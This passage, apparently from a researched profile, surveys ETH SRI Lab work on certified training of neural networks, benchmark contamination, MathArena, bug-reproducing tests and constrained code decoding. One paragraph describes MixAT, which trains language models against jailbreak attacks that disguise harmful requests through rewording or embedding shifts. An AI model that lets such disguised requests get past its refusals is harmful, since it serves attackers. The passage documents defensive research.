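IBP is exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign. If the combined matrix is *d* × *d* with no zero entries, only 2*d* − 1 of its *d*² signs can be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100 for *d* = 10. Before training, networks are far from meeting this condition. Tightness falls with the square root of a layer's width and exponentially with depth, and is only about 0.056 with 500 neurons between two linear layers.

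IBP training raises tightness, in some experiments to 0.98. This explains part of the puzzle, because bounds that are loose on an ordinary network become almost exact on one trained with them. The price is standard accuracy. On a four-layer network for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured the following:

| Training | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
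| Adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

SABR thus certified more images with far less tightness. But at 8/255, its tightness was 0.950, close to IBP's 0.977, and the two certified accuracies were almost equal (31.2% and 31.0%). This fits SABR's small gain at the larger radius in the original paper. The theorems apply to networks without ReLUs, but the same patterns appeared in experiments on networks with them. The practical advice was to make networks wider rather than deeper. Doubling the width raised SABR's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 62.84% to 63.28%.

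### Making tight relaxations trainable

The other question is why tight relaxations train badly. Earlier work, including a study from Vechev's group, had blamed the shape of the loss, which has jumps, abrupt changes and many poor local minima. Balauca's project with Müller illustrates a jump with a single neuron, *y* = ReLU(*x* + *w*) + 1, where *x* lies between −1 and 1. DeepPoly's lower bound on *y* is *w* when *w* is positive and 1 otherwise. If training tries to minimize this bound from *w* = 0.5, the slope leads *w* towards zero, and the bound approaches 0 as well. But if a step takes *w* to zero or below, the bound jumps to 1 and its slope becomes flat, so training can no longer tell which way to move *w*.

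Balauca and colleagues replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over weights with added Gaussian noise. They proved that this average is continuous and differentiable everywhere under mild conditions. Unlike in randomized smoothing, the noise affects only the weights, and only during training. Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so the paper has two ways of approximating its gradient:

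- PGPE tries pairs of opposite random changes to the weights and compares the two losses. It needs no derivatives, so it also works with relaxations that don't have them, but each update requires many evaluations.
- RGS computes ordinary gradients at a few randomly shifted weights, two in the experiments, and averages them. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE.

PGPE reversed the ranking of DeepPoly and IBP on the small MNIST network at radius 0.1. DeepPoly's certified accuracy rose from 90.04% to 91.53%, while IBP's fell from 91.23% to 87.02%. PGPE was less successful at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DeepPoly with PGPE certified 22.19% of images, compared with 25.72% for ordinary IBP training.

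RGS made larger networks possible. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a network with 1.25 million parameters reached 72.64% standard and 59.34% certified accuracy. MTL-IBP, a leading method from another group that takes a weighted sum of the adversarial and IBP losses, reached 70.60% and 56.36% with the same architecture. Smoothing explains only part of DeepPoly's success. On a smaller network with 281,000 parameters, DeepPoly without smoothing certified 53.16% of images, compared with 45.36% for IBP, so the paradox is not universal. RGS raised DeepPoly's result to 54.91%. DeepPoly also needed too much compute for the seven-layer network that most of the field uses, so the method showed that tight relaxations can work in training but didn't set new overall records.

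### What remained after retuning

Papers on certified training often copied results for competing methods from earlier publications, because rerunning those methods takes so much computation. In *CTBENCH* (2024), Mao, Balauca and Vechev reimplemented the main methods in one library, tuned them systematically and certified all the networks with MN-BaB. They also corrected errors in how existing code handled batch normalization, a step that rescales a layer's values using statistics from the current group of images. Some implementations changed these statistics partway through a training step, so different parts of the loss were effectively computed on different networks.

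The table compares certified accuracy in the original publications with the CTBench results, in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85 → 55.99 | 34.97 → 35.28 | 17.87 → 19.82 |
| SABR | 62.84 → 63.61 | 35.13 → 35.34 | 20.46 → 20.96 |
| TAPS | 61.56 → 61.27 | 35.10 → 35.25 | 20.82 → 21.58 |
| STAPS | 62.98 → 64.21 | 34.65 → 35.11 | 22.16 → 22.31 |
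| MTL-IBP | 63.24 → 64.41 | 35.44 → 35.41 | 26.09 → 27.73 |

SABR's lead over IBP shrank from 10.0 to 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, from 0.16 to 0.06 at 8/255, and from 2.6 to 1.1 on TinyImageNet. On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP overtook SABR, 93.80% to 93.68%. Compared with the best published result for a newer method on that benchmark, IBP had made 8.15% more certified errors, and retuning cut this to 2.48%. CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020 with somewhat tighter bounds, rose from 17.93% to 22.14% on TinyImageNet, ahead of SABR and TAPS. The large advantage on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is therefore real, but much of the progress reported elsewhere came from comparisons with weak baselines.

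The networks also tended to fail on the same images. Of 10,000 MNIST images at radius 0.3, 452 couldn't be certified for networks trained with any of six methods. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would be close to zero. This suggests that some images are inherently hard for this family of methods.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) revisited CTBench's tuning in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They point out that every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing methods at one setting each can mislead. They automatically searched 300 settings per method and benchmark, and kept those where neither accuracy could improve without lowering the other.

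One of their TinyImageNet networks, trained with MTL-IBP, achieved one of the strongest certified-training results of 2026, with 39.75% standard and 30.67% certified accuracy, up from 35.97% and 27.73% in CTBench. SABR improved more, from 30.58% standard and 20.96% certified accuracy to 40.61% and 28.86%, so poor tuning had caused most of its apparent weakness on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reached 81.96% and 64.11%, both higher than in the original paper.

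These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings using the test images, as is common in the field. When they used held-out CIFAR-10 training images, the results were almost always worse. Tuning on test images affects the absolute figures more than the comparison with CTBench, which was also tuned on test data.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy has hardly improved across the whole family of methods. Kaulen's team obtained 35.35% with plain IBP and 35.27% with MTL-IBP, although MTL-IBP's standard accuracy was about three points higher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which trains certifiable networks with the help of adversarially trained ones, omits this setting from its comparison of recent progress because methods that limit how fast a network's output can change are clearly ahead there. SortNet,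 one of those methods, had outperformed SABR at this radius in 2022.

### Later work

Mao has continued his doctorate at the SRI Lab and turned to Boolean networks, which compute with logic gates, and to circuit design. He also worked with Chenhao Sun, Yani Zhang and Vechev on Paper Formalizer (2026), a system for translating a paper's proofs into Lean. The current version of the paper on IBP training includes Lean proofs of all its theorems, produced with this system.

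Balauca moved from image classifiers to language models with MixAT (2025), by Csaba Dékány, Balauca and colleagues. MixAT trains a model to refuse harmful requests even when an attacker disguises them. Rewriting requests in words produces realistic attacks for training, but it is slow. Shifting the numerical vectors that represent the words is fast, but the shifted vectors don't correspond to actual text, so models trained on them often remain vulnerable to rewritten prompts. MixAT combines the two by applying small numerical shifts to requests that have already been rewritten. In tests, at least one of several attacks succeeded on fewer than 20% of requests, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences. Training took about as long as with numerical shifts alone. Unlike certified training, MixAT offers no proof that a new attack will fail.

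## Language models and code with Dekoninck and Mündler, from 2024

From 2024, Müller's work with students expanded from proofs about small image classifiers to large language models. His SRI Lab page mentions a recent turn to contamination detection and to decoding, the procedure that chooses a model's output piece by piece, but gives no reason for it. His certification papers with Mao and Balauca continued to appear until 2025. With Jasper Dekoninck, Müller studied whether benchmark scores can be trusted. With Niels Mündler, he studied code agents, which are language models that read, edit and run software in a repository to complete a task.

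### Contamination as inflated performance

Data contamination traditionally means that a model's training data included questions from the benchmark used to test it. Language models learn from so much internet text that some overlap is almost certain, which makes overlap alone weak evidence that a score is misleading. Most detectors looked for signs that a model had seen the questions, and Dekoninck, Müller and others had shown in an earlier paper that developers could easily evade them.

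In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) defined contamination by its effect rather than its cause. A model is contaminated if it scores higher on a benchmark than its score on a similar reference benchmark would predict. A developer can inflate a benchmark score without training on any test questions, by trying many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best.

The two benchmarks may differ in difficulty, so ConStat first works out how scores on one correspond to scores on the other. If *S*(*M*) is model *M*'s score on the original benchmark and *R*(*M*) its score on the reference benchmark, the estimated effect is

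δ = *S*(*M*) − *H*(*R*(*M*)).

The function *H* converts a reference score into the original score that holds the same rank among a set of other models. Suppose five such models obtained the following scores, which are invented:

| Benchmark | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Original | 35% | 44% | 52% | 59% | 65% |

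Model A scores 40% on the reference benchmark and 70% on the original. Its expected score on the original is 52%, so the estimated effect is 18 percentage points. The other 12 points of the gap arise because the original benchmark is easier. Model B scores 60% on the reference benchmark and 65% on the original, exactly as expected. B is probably the better model, even though A scores higher on the original benchmark.

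The real procedure fits a smooth curve through the pairs of scores from about 20 models and a random guesser. It then repeats the calculation many times with randomly resampled models and questions to estimate how likely it is that chance alone produced the effect.

The reference benchmark determines what the test detects. If it contains the same questions in different words, a large effect suggests that the model memorized the exact wording. If it contains new questions of the same kind, a large effect may mean that the model learned the original questions without learning the skill. A different benchmark for the same skill gives the weakest evidence, because the format may differ too, and a gap caused by format is contamination only in a loose sense. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 36 points higher on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, than its result on another mathematics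 benchmark predicted. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this was because GSM8k lets a model write out its reasoning, while the other benchmark requires an immediate choice between answers.

To check the method, they deliberately contaminated two small models in many ways, which gave 61 usable test cases. With new questions as the reference, ConStat detected 98% of the cases, compared with 71% for the best earlier detector, which had the unrealistic advantage of a threshold tuned on questions known to be clean. The only earlier method that worked without such tuning detected 16%. ConStat's estimates closely matched the true effects, which the team measured on questions it had held back from training.

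Among well-known models, ConStat found no sign of memorized wording in its reference set but several cases of poor generalization to new questions. Mistral-7B scored 39.0% on GSM8k, of which an estimated 8.3 points were inflation. For Llama-3-70B, the estimated inflation on a science benchmark was 6.6 points. For the three highest-ranked models with seven billion parameters on a popular public leaderboard in May 2024, it was about nine points each on GSM8k. These estimates are relative to the reference models, so ConStat can't detect contamination if all of those models are contaminated to the same degree.

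### MathArena and research mathematics

Dekoninck has stayed at ETH as a doctoral student. His later work without Müller tries to prevent contamination rather than detect it afterwards. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics competitions soon after the problems came out, before any model could have trained on them. The competitions are held every year, so there is a steady supply of new problems. The original version covered 162 problems from seven competitions, and software extracted and checked the models' answers.

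A language model can reach a correct final answer through unsound reasoning, but proofs are much harder to grade than final answers. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), which Dekoninck co-wrote, contains more than 5,000 proofs written by language models and judged by people. Researchers can use it to study how often a correct answer comes with a faulty proof, and how much it helps to generate several proofs and select the best. The team also trained an eight-billion-parameter model on these judgements, and it matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, at deciding whether a proof was correct.

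Competition problems soon became too easy. By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on two leading American high-school competitions and 98% on the proofs of the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, therefore turned MathArena into a platform that retires tests once they stop distinguishing between models and regularly adds harder ones. Its newer tests draw on research papers from the preceding months:

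- ArXivMath asks for a specific result, such as a number or formula, that a recent paper announced in its abstract.
- BrokenArXiv alters a recent result so that it becomes false and asks for a proof. A model passes if it points out the error or admits that it can't prove the statement.
- ArXivLean asks for a computer-checkable proof in Lean.

A language model drafts the questions and a member of the team reviews them. Models are not allowed to search the web during these tests, because the answers are in public papers. This makes the tests less like real research, where mathematicians look things up.

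In May 2026, BrokenArXiv separated the models most clearly. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time and the next-best model 38%, while many others scored below 20% because they "proved" the false statements. Top models are already close to the maximum score on ArXivMath, so the platform will need harder questions again. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on the sets from early 2026, and LLM Reference, a site that tracks model scores, lists Claude Opus 5 at 91.3% on the June set of 49 problems, though the two scores aren't strictly comparable because the problems differ. Several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, have cited MathArena results when releasing models.

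The platform also tested language models as graders. Three of them marked the 2026 Olympiad proofs before people reviewed the marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66.1%, far above the final mark of 47.0%, while GPT-5.4 gave them 47.0%. The three graders' combined mark was 46.4%, close to the final mark even though Gemini's was much too high.

By autumn 2026, Dekoninck was also helping to build systems that do research mathematics. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists him in the eight-member team behind ProofCouncil, led by Tim Gehrunger, a co-author of *Beyond Benchmarks*. ProofCouncil coordinates several commercial models. In October 2026 it solved nine of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published, according to First Proof (2026), the non-profit that ran the test. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models inside it, solved seven on its own. The whole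 test cost $1,888 with ProofCouncil and $36 with GPT-6 Astra alone. ProofCouncil was better at citing earlier work, but reviewers gave a third of its answers negative average marks for exposition.

### SWT-Bench: tests that reproduce a bug

Mündler, a doctoral student under Vechev since July 2024, had worked on formal verification before joining the lab. In 2021 he won a best paper award for using the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that an implementation of a common data structure was correct. He had also co-founded a company that worked on smart contracts.

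Mündler's first paper with Müller, *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024), measured how well language models can write software tests from a user's bug report and the surrounding code. Developers ideally write a test that fails because of the reported bug, which confirms the problem and later shows whether a proposed fix works.

SWT-Bench adapts SWE-bench, an established benchmark in which models have to fix real bugs reported in 12 Python projects. Each bug report comes with the fix that the developers accepted. SWT-Bench runs every generated test before and after applying this fix. A submission succeeds if at least one of its tests changes from failing to passing and none fails after the fix.

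If a calendar program crashes on 29 February, a test that enters this date fails before the fix and passes afterwards, so it reproduces the bug. A test that enters 1 March passes both times, so it is harmless but does not reproduce the bug. A test with a typing error fails both times and makes the whole submission unsuccessful. The rule requires only the accepted fix, so any collection of repaired bugs can become a testing benchmark.

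Mündler and colleagues removed 311 reports for which the accepted fix didn't pass its own tests reliably, which left 1,983. To save money, they ran their experiments on a subset of 276. The main comparison used GPT-4 throughout:

| Method | Bugs reproduced |
|---|---|
| One request to the model, standard format for code changes | 3.6% |
| One request, simplified format | 9.4% |
| AutoCodeRover, a code agent | 9.1% |
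| Aider, a code agent | 12.7% |
| Libro, a specialized test generator | 14.1% |
| SWE-agent, a code agent | 15.9% |
| SWE-agent, told to run its tests before submitting | 18.5% |

The simplified format helped because GPT-4 often got line numbers wrong in the standard one, which made the whole change unusable. SWE-agent was designed to fix bugs, but it outperformed the specialized tool with little more than new instructions. The rates are low partly because GPT-4 was the underlying model, so they are better evidence of how the methods compared in 2024 than of what agents can do now. Different methods also succeeded on different bugs, so the four best together reproduced 87, compared with 51 for the best one alone.

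Success at writing a test for a bug was largely unrelated to success at fixing it. SWE-agent reproduced 44 of the 276 bugs, fixed 50, and did both for seven. If the two were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 44 × 50 / 276, or about eight.

Generated tests can still help to select fixes. When the team kept only the SWE-agent fixes that passed the agent's own tests, 47.8% of the remaining fixes were correct, more than double the share without the filter. But the filter also discarded four out of five correct fixes, so it suits tools for which a wrong fix is worse than none. Passing a test also shows only that the program behaves properly in the case tested, whereas the certificates in Müller's earlier work covered every input in a region.

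### Guarantees on generated code

Mündler brought formal guarantees back in a project without Müller. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that prevents models from writing code that breaks a programming language's type rules. These rules forbid, for example, storing text in a variable meant for a number. Normally a compiler finds such errors only once the program is complete.

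A language model generates a program in short pieces called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the decoder picks one. The constrained decoder accepts a token only if the program so far, with that token added, could still become a correctly typed program. Otherwise, it tries another token.

This check has to look ahead. Suppose a TypeScript program declares that *n* is a number, and the model has just written "n = name", where *name* is text. The decoder can't reject this yet, because the model might continue with ".length", which gives the number of characters. But it must reject a semicolon, which would end the statement with text where a number belongs. The method makes these decisions with prefix automata, machines that read a program piece by piece and only enter states from which a valid program can still be reached.

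Mündler and his co-authors developed the method for a small model programming language and then extended it to TypeScript. It more than halved compilation errors when language models wrote, translated or repaired code, and the programs also worked as intended more often. Some programs still failed to compile, and a type check can't determine whether a program does what its user wanted. Later work by others, including *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), has adopted the formal framework.

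Dekoninck and Mündler then worked together, again without Müller, on *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025). Diffusion language models start with a sequence of blanks and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, so a half-finished program can have gaps anywhere. The decoder has to determine whether any way of filling the gaps gives valid code.

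After each new token, the method checks whether the remaining gaps can still be filled to produce text that the language's grammar allows. If they can't, the decoder rejects the token. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for this check, which works for formats such as C++ and JSON. However, *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) reports that existing grammar constraints for diffusion models can still accept tokens that leave no valid way to finish, and proposes a more reliable check.

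*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write complete backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server, and whether those backends are secure. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 software frameworks. Even the best of the 11 models tested, all from early 2025 or before, rarely wrote programs that were both working and secure.

### LogicStar AI and the AGENTS.md study

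Müller's work on code agents overlapped with his move into industry. The ConStat and SWT-Bench papers both list him at LogicStar AI as well as ETH. According to INSAIT, he founded the company with Boris Paskalev, its chief executive, and Veselin Raychev, its chief architect. Paskalev and Raychev had run DeepCode, a code analysis company that became part of the security firm Snyk. Vechev is LogicStar's adviser. The company develops agents that reproduce and fix bugs without human help, the two tasks SWT-Bench studied. It has offices in Zurich and Sofia, and it announced in March 2025 that it had joined ETH's AI centre as an affiliate (LogicStar AI, *ETH AI Center Affiliation*, 2025).

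The collaboration with Mündler, who now publishes as Mündler-Sasahara, continued across LogicStar and ETH. He is the second author of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026), written with Müller and Raychev at LogicStar and Vechev at ETH, among others. The paper examines the widespread use of files, often named AGENTS.md, that describe a project's code and give instructions to code agents. More than 60,000 public projects have such a file, and AI companies recommend them, but nobody had rigorously tested whether they help.

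Existing benchmarks were unsuitable because their projects had no such files. The team built CTXBench, with 138 tasks from 12 less well-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file. An agent drafted the task descriptions and most of the tests, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They also used 300 SWE-bench tasks, for which only automatically generated files were available. They ran four combinations of agent and model on each task with no file, with a generated file and, on CTXBench, with the developers' file. The table shows average changes compared with having no file.

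| Benchmark | Context file | Tasks solved | *p*-value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Generated | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| CTXBench | Generated | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| CTXBench | Developers' own | +2.4% | 0.21 | up to +19% |

None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant, but the increase in cost with generated files clearly was. The developers' files also did significantly better than the generated ones (*p* = 0.038). With 138 tasks and one attempt per task, the study can't exclude a small benefit from the developers' files. The evidence against generated files is stronger, because they raised costs on both benchmarks without any sign of improvement.

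The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. Most of the files described how the code was organized, but these descriptions didn't help agents find the relevant parts sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting handwritten ones to requirements that an agent couldn't learn from the project's existing documentation.

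The results may not hold for less common programming languages, since models' training already covers Python and its tools well. The study also measured only whether agents completed their tasks. A file that makes agents follow a team's conventions could be worth the extra cost even if it doesn't help them complete more tasks. A later study by other researchers, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), tests whether it matters how agents receive the information. It compares a full file at the start of each session with a hint that lets the agent look up documentation when needed.
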